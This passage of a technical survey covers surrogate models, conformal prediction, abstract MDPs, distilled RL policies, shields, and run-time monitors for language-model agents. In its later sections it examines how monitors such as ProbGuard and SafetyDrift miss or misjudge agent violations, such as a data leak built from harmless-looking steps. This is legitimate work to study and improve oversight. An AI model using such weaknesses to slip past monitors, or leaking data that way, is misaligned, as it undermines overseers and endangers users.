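The limit on the surrogate's error has to cover everything that moves. If the obstacle is a cyclist whose path the surrogate also predicts to within 0.5 m, both errors can reduce the gap, and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.8 m. The error limit also has to be small compared with the safety margin. In the speeding example, a surrogate with an error of up to 0.5 can't establish that the run that reached 119.6 is safe, because the true speed could be 120.1.

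Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, define such a surrogate formally. Let $\theta$ stand for the conditions of a run, such as the starting position and speed. Let $\gamma(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest in the simulator, such as the robustness value, and $\hat\mu(\theta)$ the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate has error at most $\delta$ if

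$$|\gamma(\theta) - \hat\mu(\theta)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every possible } \theta.$$

This is hard to establish, because it covers every possible run and the analyst can test only some of them.

An engineer who has the system's software can try to build a surrogate that preserves the relevant behaviour by construction. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, did this for a drone that must release a parachute when its battery runs low. A software fault prevented the release outside a certain range of altitudes. Their surrogate keeps only two of the drone's operating modes and two variables, battery level and altitude, and still reproduces the fault. They state that the surrogate and the full system agree for all relevant settings, but their evidence is a comparison of the two systems' verdicts on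 a set of tested configurations. If another fault blocked the parachute only during landing, the surrogate would miss it because it has no landing mode.

### Conformal prediction

A statistical method called conformal prediction gives a limit that holds for most runs instead of all of them. It works for any surrogate, however the analyst fitted it:

1. Run the simulator $n$ times on fresh random inputs that played no part in fitting the surrogate.
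2. For each run, record the largest distance between the predicted and the simulated path.
3. Sort the $n$ distances. For coverage of $1-\varepsilon$, take the $k$th smallest as the limit, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.

If the next run comes from the same source as the first $n$, its distance is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

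With 200 calibration runs and 95% coverage, $k$ is 191. If the 191st distance is 0.5 m, the next run stays within 0.5 m of its prediction with a probability of at least 95%. For 99.9% coverage, however, $k$ is 201, and there are only 200 distances. The method then gives no finite limit. A finite limit requires

$$n \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 999 runs for 99.9% coverage. For a failure rate of one in a million, it is 999,999 runs, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the cost of establishing that something is very rare.

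The 99.9% coverage from 999 runs is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. With 999 runs, the limit is the largest distance recorded, and there is a 37% chance that it covers less than 99.9% of future runs. To be 95% sure that it covers at least 99.9%, the analyst needs about 3,000 runs, which is also the number needed to show by counting failures that a failure rate is below one in 1,000.

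The coverage is also an average over situations. Suppose 1% of the simulated roads are icy, and the surrogate is wrong about all of them but right about the rest. A limit with 99% coverage would then be valid even though it fails on every icy road. If the car later drives in a region where 20% of the roads are icy, the coverage falls to 80%. Fan and colleagues point out that coverage for each individual situation is a much stronger property and is hard to achieve without further assumptions.

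### A test on cars, aircraft and an artificial pancreas

Fan and colleagues used conformal prediction to map which starting conditions are safe. Their program simulates a region of conditions, fits a surrogate to half of the runs, and uses the other half to calculate the limit $d$. If the surrogate's lowest predicted robustness value in the region is greater than $d$, the program labels the region safe, meaning that a random run from it has at least a 95% probability of meeting the requirement. If the result is unclear, the program splits the region and tries again.

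One test system was a lane-keeping assistant trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards. The car had to settle close to the centre of its lane within two seconds and stay there. The analysis program labelled 77% of the starting conditions safe, 22% unsafe and just under 1% unknown. It used 100 simulations per region, 50 of them for calibration, which was enough for 95% coverage.

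The results for a simulated artificial pancreas are less convincing. The program had to identify which combinations of meal times and sizes would keep a diabetic patient's blood glucose below a limit for a day. For a patient who eats five meals, it labelled every combination safe, but a separate check found that 6.6% were unsafe, more than the 5% a safe label allows.

The small number of simulations probably contributed to this. The program used ten per region, which left only five for calibration. With five distances, the formula requires the sixth smallest, which doesn't exist. A finite limit at 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration runs. Fan and colleagues write that their method can give the required guarantee with any number of simulations, because a poor surrogate only makes the interval wider. By their formula, the interval for the pancreas should have been infinitely wide,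 so the verdict should have been "unknown".

The program also made errors in the other direction. For an F-16 fighter jet with an automatic ground-avoidance system, it labelled 96% of the starting conditions unsafe, and the map did not match the simulator well. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the very irregular boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and to the program's conservative labelling. They suggest running more simulations per region or using a different surrogate.

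### When the surrogate misses a way to crash

Analysts also use surrogates to estimate how often a vehicle will crash. The surrogate predicts which scenarios lead to crashes, and importance sampling then concentrates the simulator runs on those scenarios. This works badly if the surrogate predicts only some of the crashes.

Suppose a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes too hard, which happens in 2 of every 100,000 trips, and when a motorcycle cuts in, which happens in 8 of every 100,000. The true crash probability is 0.0001. The runs used to fit the surrogate happened to include only braking crashes, so the analyst makes hard braking much more common and leaves motorcycles as rare as before. In 1,000 new runs, about half end in a braking crash. After weighting, the estimate is 0.00002, with a 95% margin of error of about 6%.

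The estimate is too low by a factor of five, but this probably won't be visible in the data, because there is a 92% chance that the 1,000 runs contain no motorcycle crash. As with importance sampling on a learned chain, the narrow margin of error doesn't account for errors in the model.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents Deep-PrAE, a method that reduces this risk by treating a situation as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe. It assumes that the analyst can define the conditions so that increasing any of them never makes a dangerous situation safe. For example, the conditions might be how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how slippery the road is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a run with braking at 0.9 and slipperiness at 0.6 ends safely, every run with lower values of both must be safe too. The situations that no safe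 run rules out form an outer set, which contains every possible crash.

If all combinations are equally likely, that one safe run rules out 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of them. A second safe run, with braking at 0.6 and slipperiness at 0.9, raises the total to 72%, so the crash probability is at most 28%. Further safe runs lower this limit. Deep-PrAE approximates the outer set with a neural network and estimates its probability by importance sampling. The result is meant as an upper limit on the crash probability, so a crash region missing from the data makes the estimate too cautious instead of too optimistic.

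The limit depends on the assumption that milder conditions are never more dangerous than severe ones. A car that ignores gentle braking by the vehicle ahead but reacts to hard braking would violate this assumption, because gentle braking could then be more dangerous. The method also can't account for conditions that the analyst left out, so the outer set doesn't cover motorcycles if they weren't simulated.

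### From the simulator to the vehicle

The failures in the competition and the guarantees of conformal prediction all concern simulators. A simulator may have the wrong tyre grip or sensor delay, so a real car might not crash where a replay shows the simulated car crashing, or it might crash where the simulated car doesn't. An engineer can often check for the first kind of error by repeating the scenario on a test track. The second kind is harder to find because the simulation doesn't indicate which scenarios to try.

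A distance limit can in principle also cover this gap. If the car on the track never differs from the simulated car by more than 0.4 m, the engineer subtracts that too. The guaranteed distance from the parked lorry is then 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9 m. But the 0.4 m comes from a limited number of physical tests, so it has the same weaknesses as a limit from calibration runs. If the tests were done on a dry track, the limit doesn't apply to icy roads.

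The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, therefore requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools that a manufacturer uses for virtual tests. The manufacturer has to document what the tools can represent and their limits, check the software for errors, compare its results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The UN's guidelines on assessing automated driving (the New Assessment/Test Method) contain a similar framework. Under either framework, a surrogate fitted to a simulator adds another model whose errors the manufacturer has to account for.

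## Abstract models and distilled policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, which earlier sections called a strategy. The policy is usually a neural network, and the environment is often a simulator or a physical space whose equations nobody has written down. A model checker can rarely handle either directly, so analysts distil them into smaller models. The environment becomes an MDP with a few hundred or a few thousand states, and the policy becomes a decision tree, a short program or an automaton.

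The small MDP may be wrong about what an action leads to, and the distilled policy may choose a different action than the network would.

### How far errors in the small MDP can spread

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, prove a limit on how much errors in the small MDP can distort its predictions:

$$\left|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)\right| \le \frac{L_R+\gamma\,K_V\,L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

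- $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on. $\bar Q$ is the same quantity in the small MDP.
- $\phi$ is the state abstraction, which maps each detailed state $s$ to a state $\phi(s)$ of the small MDP.
- $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size.
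- $L_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step.
- $L_P$ is the largest error in the predicted next state. It is a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one.
- $K_V$ is the smoothness of the value, the most that $\bar Q$ can change per unit of distance between two states of the small MDP.

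To prove the bound, let $D$ be the largest difference between $Q$ and $\bar Q$. Error in the first step's reward contributes at most $L_R$ to this difference, error in the next state at most $\gamma K_V L_P$, and error in all later steps at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le L_R + \gamma K_V L_P + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

To use this for safety, the analyst sets the reward to 1 when a run first enters an unsafe state and to 0 otherwise. The value is then a discounted failure probability. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, the reward error is zero, the transition error is 0.001 and the smoothness is 1. The bound is

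$$\frac{0.99 \times 1 \times 0.001}{0.01} = 0.099.$$

Even if the small MDP never fails, the true failure probability could be almost 10%, so this model is not accurate enough to certify a failure rate of 1%. That would require a transition error of about 0.0001. Like the approximate simulation bounds described earlier, this bound grows with the length of the run. A discount of 0.99 is equivalent to giving each run a 1% chance of ending at every step, so runs last about 100 steps on average.

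Discounting can also hide failures. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted failure probability of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and would meet a 1% limit. Raising the factor to 0.999 increases this discounted probability to 61%, but it also raises the bound from 0.099 to 0.999, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Training the small MDP

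Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, build the small MDP from the runs of a policy that has already been through training:

1. The policy runs in the environment, and the program records every transition.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each detailed state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, which allows between 512 and 65,536 states. The encoder reserves some bits for labels such as "unsafe", so a safe and an unsafe situation can never share a state.
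3. Other networks predict the next string of bits and the reward, and reconstruct the detailed state from the bits.
4. A new policy learns to imitate the original one while seeing only the bits. This is the distilled policy.

The program adjusts all these parts together to make the recorded transitions as likely as possible. One danger is that the encoder learns to give nearly every situation the same bits. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the whole state space shrank to two states when the program replayed its recordings evenly. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this partly by replaying transitions from rarely used states more often.

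This training minimises quantities related to the errors in the bound, rather than the errors themselves. The later method in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) includes those errors in its training objective. It distils policies up to ten times faster and needs fewer precautions against collapse.

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) uses clustering to learn an MDP. The method reduces each state to a few variables, groups similar states into clusters, and runs a version of ALERGIA on the sequences of clusters and actions. ALERGIA can split a cluster again if its members have different futures. The method then computes a policy from the learned MDP, tries it in the environment, and adds the new runs to the data, repeating until the policy reliably solves the task. In LunarLander, a game about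 landing a spacecraft, the resulting policies scored as well as or better than policies from deep reinforcement learning.

The first step of this method is risky for a safety analysis because it keeps only the variables that best predict the agent's actions. If a warehouse robot ignores people who cross its path, their positions don't help predict its actions, so this step may drop those variables. The learned MDP would then lack the information that explains the robot's collisions.

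### What the check certifies

Once training is over, the analyst can measure the transition error by running the distilled policy in the environment. After each step, the program looks up the probability $\bar P$ that the small MDP gave to the state that actually came next. Over $T$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat L_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[1-\bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t),a_t\big)\Big].$$

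Delgrange and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for it. After $\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of an upper limit on the true average error, with confidence $1-\delta$. Their experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, which requires about 33,400 steps. (The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run usually resemble each other, so in practice the analyst may need more.)

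The average difference in discounted failure probability between the small MDP and the environment is then at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 times the transition error $L_P$ when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. The first three columns below come from the 2023 experiments, and the last is this bound, calculated from them.

| Task | Failure probability in the small MDP | Upper limit on the transition error | Resulting limit on the difference |
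|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 13 or 64 provides no information. The failure probabilities in the second column may be accurate, but the guarantee doesn't show that they are. The 2021 method had similar transition errors, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

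Part of the problem is that the estimate counts randomness as error. Suppose the next state depends on a fair coin toss and the small MDP has both probabilities exactly right. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to whichever state comes next, so the estimated error is 0.5 although the true error is zero. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the true errors to be lower than the estimates in many cases, but a certificate has to be based on the upper limit. To certify a 1% failure rate, the estimate would have to be below about 0.0001, which is possible only if the next state is almost perfectly predictable. Measuring it to within 0.00005 at the same confidence would take about 1.3 billion steps.

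The small MDPs seem to be better than these limits suggest. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the average discounted reward in the environment with the value computed from the small MDP, which can lie anywhere between −50 and 50 when rewards are scaled as their theory requires. The two differed by 0.04 for LunarLander and by 2.2 to 4.3 for the other four tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the models capture typical behaviour, but not that they capture rare failures, which hardly change an average.

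### How rarely visited states escape the guarantee

The original bound uses the largest error over all states, which nobody can measure in a large environment. Gelada and colleagues therefore also prove a version that uses the average error over the states the policy visits, and the check above measures this average. They note in a footnote that the values may be inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits.

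The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) illustrates the danger with the example of a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely used shortcut as more rewarding. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training runs contained no forklifts there.

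Suppose the shortcut accounts for one step in 10,000, and the model is completely wrong about it but perfect everywhere else. The average transition error is then 0.0001, and the limit on the average difference in failure probability is 0.0099. This guarantee is correct for the policy that produced the data, but it no longer applies once the robot starts using the shortcut on every trip, even though the model and the warehouse haven't changed.

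The average can mislead even if the policy stays the same. A safety verdict usually concerns a whole run, so it depends on the value in the starting state. If runs last 200 steps and all begin in the same state, that state accounts for one step in 200. An average difference of 0.0099 then allows a difference of up to 0.0099 × 200, or about 2, in the starting state, which is again no effective limit.

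A similar factor appears in the guarantee for the state abstraction. For two detailed states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that share a state of the small MDP, Delgrange and colleagues prove that their discounted failure probabilities differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)}+\frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right),$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the fraction of steps the policy spends in $s$. With the same transition error of 0.0001, two states that each account for one step in 10,000 have a limit of 198. So the guarantee is weakest for unusual situations, where a wrong merge is also hardest to notice.

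Delgrange writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the agent learns, so that a verifier could mark the shortcut as uncertified and send the robot to collect more data there. A related approach is to keep a set of models that all fit the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement in every model. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite environments. Recent work extends the theory to deep networks, but Delgrange writes that it doesn't yet provide practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

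### Verifying a tree and deploying a network

All these guarantees apply to the distilled policy, not the original network. Analysts may be tempted to treat the two as interchangeable because Delgrange and colleagues found that the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals.

VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, shows why the difference matters. It turns a neural network policy into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the pole leaning more than two degrees to the left?" that ends in an action. Simply fitting a tree to the network's recorded choices works badly, because one early mistake can take the tree into situations the network never visited. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the agent, asks the network what it would have done in each situation, adds the answers to the training data and fits a new tree.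 It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would cost a lot of future reward. (If the reward hardly penalises a hazard, the tree may be careless there.)

A solver can analyse such a tree together with the equations of the environment. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses at a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps the pole in CartPole stable.

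If the tree controls the deployed agent, the proof holds for that agent, provided the equations describe the environment correctly. If the analyst verifies the tree but deploys the network, the proof covers a run only until the tree and the network first choose different actions.

Suppose the tree is provably safe, and the network agrees with it on 99.9% of steps. If the disagreements occur independently, a run of 200 steps contains at least one with probability

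$$1-0.999^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

Most disagreements may be harmless, but the proof shows only that the network's failure probability is at most 18%. To lower this limit to 1% with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 300 runs of the network without a disagreement. But 300 runs without a failure would establish the same limit without the tree or the proof.

Agreement on familiar data also doesn't reliably predict agreement on unfamiliar data. Friedman and colleagues tested this for language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, simplified the networks' internal representations, and compared the simplified versions with the originals. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on data like the training data and less closely on new kinds of structure.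 In some cases the simplified version failed on new structure that the original handled correctly, and in others it did better than the original. When the simplified version does better, an analyst who tests only that version would miss the original's failures. The parity automata described earlier could mislead an analyst in this way, because they stayed correct on long sequences where the networks failed.

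The safest response is to deploy the distilled policy, but this isn't always possible. Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. They suggest that a failed distillation is a sign that the original policy isn't robust.

### Shields learned during training

A small MDP can also protect an agent while it learns. A shield is a program that uses the MDP to block dangerous actions. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn the MDP from the agent's own runs, so the shield can work in an unknown environment.

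Let $v(s,a)$ be the highest probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shield blocks $a$ if

$$v(s,a) < \lambda \cdot \max_{a'} v(s,a').$$

The experiments used $h = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Even if the best action is completely safe, the shield therefore allows one with a 5% chance of failure. An agent that takes such a risk on 20 separate occasions fails with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Because the shield checks only two steps ahead, it can also let the agent into a dead end whose danger is three steps away.

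The agents had to cross 24 grids with pits and slippery tiles. After every 1,000 training runs, the program learned a new Markov decision process from all the runs so far and built a new shield. For the first 1,000 runs, the shield allowed everything. After that, the shields treated any action the agent had not yet tried in a state as harmless. Tappler and colleagues chose this rule because blocking all untried actions would prevent the agent from exploring. The rule also means an early shield can't block a hazard until the agent has run into it. They write that the agent has to experience some safety violations to learn from them, and that the method can't enforce absolute safety.

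In the fourth-smallest of the "zigzag" grids, where the direct route passes close to the pits, at first agents with and without shields fell into a pit in almost every run. The shielded agents started to reach the goal after about 7,000 training runs, and the unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the two largest zigzag grids, the unshielded agents didn't reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 runs. Even with a shield, the number of falls in the largest grid varied widely between repetitions until the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some learned MDPs may have lacked safety-relevant information. In the smallest zigzag grids and in all grids of another layout, the shield made hardly any difference.

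For the shield that stays in place after training, they recommend the opposite rule, which treats every untried action as unsafe. This rule is much more cautious, but it doesn't protect against actions that the agent has tried only a few times. If a tile makes the agent slip into a pit 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts all go well. If they do, the learned MDP gives the slip a probability of zero, and the shield allows the move.

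### Overstating the known hazards

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses a state abstraction that can overestimate the explored unsafe regions but never underestimate them. A program draws boxes around all the unsafe states the agent has visited. The boxes may also include some safe states, up to a limit the analyst sets.

Suppose a warehouse robot has collided with a shelf at three nearby points. The program might cover all three with one box and treat the whole box as dangerous, including gaps the robot could have passed through. The robot may lose a useful route, but the model won't label any of the three points safe.

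A model checker then looks for a small part of the learned MDP in which the failure probability exceeds the permitted level. The program turns this counterexample into a simulation in which the agent practises and is penalised for every failure. This moves some of the trial and error out of the real environment. In preliminary experiments, it reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning methods and 29.1% compared with earlier work on the same problem.

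Some violations are unavoidable with this method, because it assumes that everything outside the boxes is safe until the agent discovers otherwise. The abstraction over-approximates only the hazards the agent has already met, which is not enough for a safety proof. The transition probabilities are ordinary frequencies from the recordings, so they can be too low even for a known hazard.

### Comparing agents from the same starting point

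An inaccurate model can still be useful for choosing what to test. In *Differential Safety Testing of Deep RL Agents Enabled by Automata Learning* (2023), Tappler and Aichernig learn an MDP of the environment and use it to bring agents into situations worth testing. The agents then take over in the real environment, the computer game Super Mario Bros., and the testers compare how often each one fails. The statistical guarantee comes from these test runs, so it holds even if the learned MDP is inaccurate.

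Suppose two agents each start 100 times from the same difficult jump, and one fails 30 times and the other 12 times. If they were equally safe there, a difference this large would occur by chance in less than 1% of such comparisons. A poor MDP might have made the testers miss this difference by leading them to an easier jump where both agents succeed, but it could not have produced a false difference.

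The comparison shows only which agent is safer in the situations tested. If both agents have the same weakness, for instance because they trained on the same levels, they may fail equally often, and the test would then show no difference. Testers therefore also have to compare each agent's failure rate with a fixed limit.

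## Markov models fitted to the traces of language-model agents

In reinforcement learning, an analyst can often measure a small model's error by running the agent in a simulator for tens of thousands of steps. Runs of a language-model agent are slower and more expensive, so many published models of such agents are based on much less data, from 20 runs for each of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' models to a few hundred. Several of these models are meant to raise an alarm while the agent is working, which is less demanding than certifying the agent in advance.

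### ProbGuard: 30 traces per model

ProbGuard is a monitor that estimates, at each step of a run, how likely the run is to stay safe. In its 2026 version, Wang and Wei and their two co-authors tested it on a household agent and a self-driving system. It works as follows:

1. Experts write yes/no questions about the situation, and each combination of answers is a state.
2. A program counts the transitions in the traces and adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible.
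3. During a new run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state.
4. If this probability is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

With $\theta = 0.9$, for example, the monitor intervenes when the estimated risk of a violation exceeds 10%.

One of their own examples shows how much depends on the questions. A household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago and an agent that left nine minutes ago give the same three answers, so the chain assigns them the same risk. (For driving rules with a deadline, ProbGuard avoids this by including a countdown in the state.)

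Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 traces. By their own analysis, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 traces for the driving models and 530 to 100,000 for the household models. The household figures are for a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once. These requirements range from 6 to more than 3,000 times the number of traces they used. They chose 30 to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data, and they don't claim to have certified the models.

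The Okamoto bound also gives 185 runs for simply counting violations. With 30 runs, the same formula allows an error of up to 25 percentage points. A violation risk estimated at 10% from the chain could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 35%, even if the chain's states are perfect.

An estimate of 100,000 traces is probably too low. The number of visits needed grows with the square of $B$, the conditioning factor introduced earlier, which was as high as 481 for the household models. At that value, the published stopping rule requires at least 15 million visits to every state. For 100,000 traces to be enough, each would have to visit every state about 150 times, which is unlikely for tasks such as putting an object in a cupboard.

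For driving, the stronger guarantee cannot be achieved in practice. The car stays in the same state from one control cycle to the next with a probability above 99.9%, and $B$ is between 10 million and 100 million. Even if $B$ is 10 million, the rule requires more than six quadrillion visits to every state. ProbGuard records ten states per second, so this would take about 20 million years of driving.

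Wang and Wei therefore use unsmoothed frequencies for driving and accept the weaker guarantee. One drawback is that the model gives probability zero to any route to a crash that is missing from the 30 traces. Another is that the theorem behind the weaker guarantee concerns the probability of failing from the start of a run, whereas the monitor needs the probability from the current point in the run. In the earlier example of an agent that opens files, the fitted chain gave the correct probability from the start (10%) but gave 32.5% instead of 25% from the current point.

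Neither guarantee covers a poor choice of states. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their bounds limit estimation error but not error from an inadequate abstraction.

### What ProbGuard's tests found

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. These tests show that the method works with different kinds of system, but they are not evidence about language-model agents. Wang and Wei measured the average warning time before a violation in seven scenarios and the false-alarm rate on safe runs from six other scenarios.

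| Threshold $\theta$ | False alarms on safe runs | Longest average warning | Scenarios with less than one second of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 15.8 seconds | 3 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 23.0 seconds | 2 of 7 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 38.7 seconds | 1 of 7 |

The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, which Wang and Wei describe as a 100% detection rate. At the strictest threshold this rate means little, because the alarm also goes off in every safe run. At the threshold without false alarms, the warning in one scenario came an average of 0.01 seconds before the violation. The monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to compute a risk, so the violation would happen before the alarm.

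The 0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If runs of the same scenario are so similar that each scenario counts as a single test, six tests without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

Wang and Wei call the predicted risks well calibrated. In a left-turn scenario, for example, the chain predicts a 47% risk of collision for a slow car, or 57% if another vehicle has priority. The higher risk in the second case is plausible, but to test calibration, they would have to collect many runs with a predicted risk of about 47% and check that about 47% of them end in a collision.

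The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

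Any monitor can reduce unsafe runs by stopping the agent more often, so it should be compared with stopping runs at random. At $\theta = 0.5$, unsafe runs fell by 47% and completed tasks by 31%. Stopping 47% of runs at random would have reduced both by 47%. The chain therefore contains some information about which runs are dangerous.

The cause of the improvement in the last row is less clear. The warning names the safety rule the agent is about to break, and such a reminder might help even without a chain. Comparing the results with those of an agent that gets the same reminder at every step would separate the two effects.

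These results are also about common failures. Almost all the percentages are consistent with a total of 192 runs. If so, 2.6% is five runs, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% reduction in unsafe runs from the warnings as evidence for run-time monitoring, but note that such monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. They rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

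### SafetyDrift: three misleading results

An agent may leak data through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor for such sequences. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 traces.

Their program tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The first two values can only rise during a run, so the state keeps a record that the agent has read a confidential file, as the earlier confidential-file example required.

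They fitted a Markov chain to 285 of the traces and tested the monitor on the other 72. It detected 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%, 95% interval 83% to 99%) and gave false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%, 95% interval 5% to 27%).

Some of what the chain seems to show about agents comes from how it was built. According to Dhodapkar and Pishori, every agent eventually violates safety if left unsupervised, but 171 of the 357 runs (48%) ended without a violation. The chain has no state for a finished task, so a run that ends safely stops contributing transitions. "Violated" is the only end state, and every other state has a path to it, so the probability of reaching it must be 1. With a state for finished tasks, the chain would have reproduced the violation rate in its traces, about 52%. The anonymous browsing model described earlier had the same fault.

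Dhodapkar and Pishori reply that the result applies only to agents that run indefinitely. They base the monitor on the risk within the next five steps, because real agents finish. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it. From the critical level, the chain has a 7% risk of a violation at each step, or about 30% within five steps. If a run at this level also has a 20% chance of finishing before each step, the risk within five steps is only 17%.

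The chain also makes a mild risk look worse than a critical one. The probability of a violation within five steps is 46.3% from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level. This happens because the chain pools different kinds of task. Runs at the mild level are mostly communication tasks, which nearly always go on to a violation under the program's rules, while critical runs come from all categories. Dhodapkar and Pishori point this out and fit a separate chain to each category. They report that higher levels carry higher risk within each category.

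Finally, the data don't have the Markov property. A chi-squared test rejects it ($p < 0.001$), and a second-order model, which uses the previous state as well as the current one, predicts the next state correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the first-order model. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations, where whether a language model repeats a behaviour depends mostly on the latest turn but also on the two turns before it. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that the extra memory makes no practical difference, because a monitor based on the second-order chain had exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates.

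### Whether the chain or the task category predicts violations

There may be a simpler reason why the second-order monitor performed the same.

| Category | Traces | Violations | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 96% to 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 1% to 11% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 0.4% to 10% |

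A rule could ignore the Markov chain and raise an alarm in every communication and data-handling run, and in no other run. Over all 357 traces, this rule catches 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and gives false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The test set has the same proportions as the full set, so it should contain 36 violations and 4 safe runs from these two categories. The rule would then catch 36 of the 38 violations and give false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs, the same results as the monitor.

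The fitted probabilities support the same conclusion. The five-step risk is at least 56% from every state in data handling, at least 85% from the mild and elevated levels in communication, and below 5% from every state in the two technical categories. With any single threshold between 5% and 56%, the monitor's alarms depend almost entirely on the category, so a more accurate chain would hardly change them.

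The monitor did much better than a keyword filter, which detected 44.7% of violations, and a language model that judged each step, which detected 52.6%. Both also raised more false alarms than the monitor. But neither used the task category. The chain may still help with timing, since its alarms come an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A fair test would compare the chain with the category rule on tasks that were not in the training data. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the traces at random within each category, so most test runs probably repeat a task from the training set.

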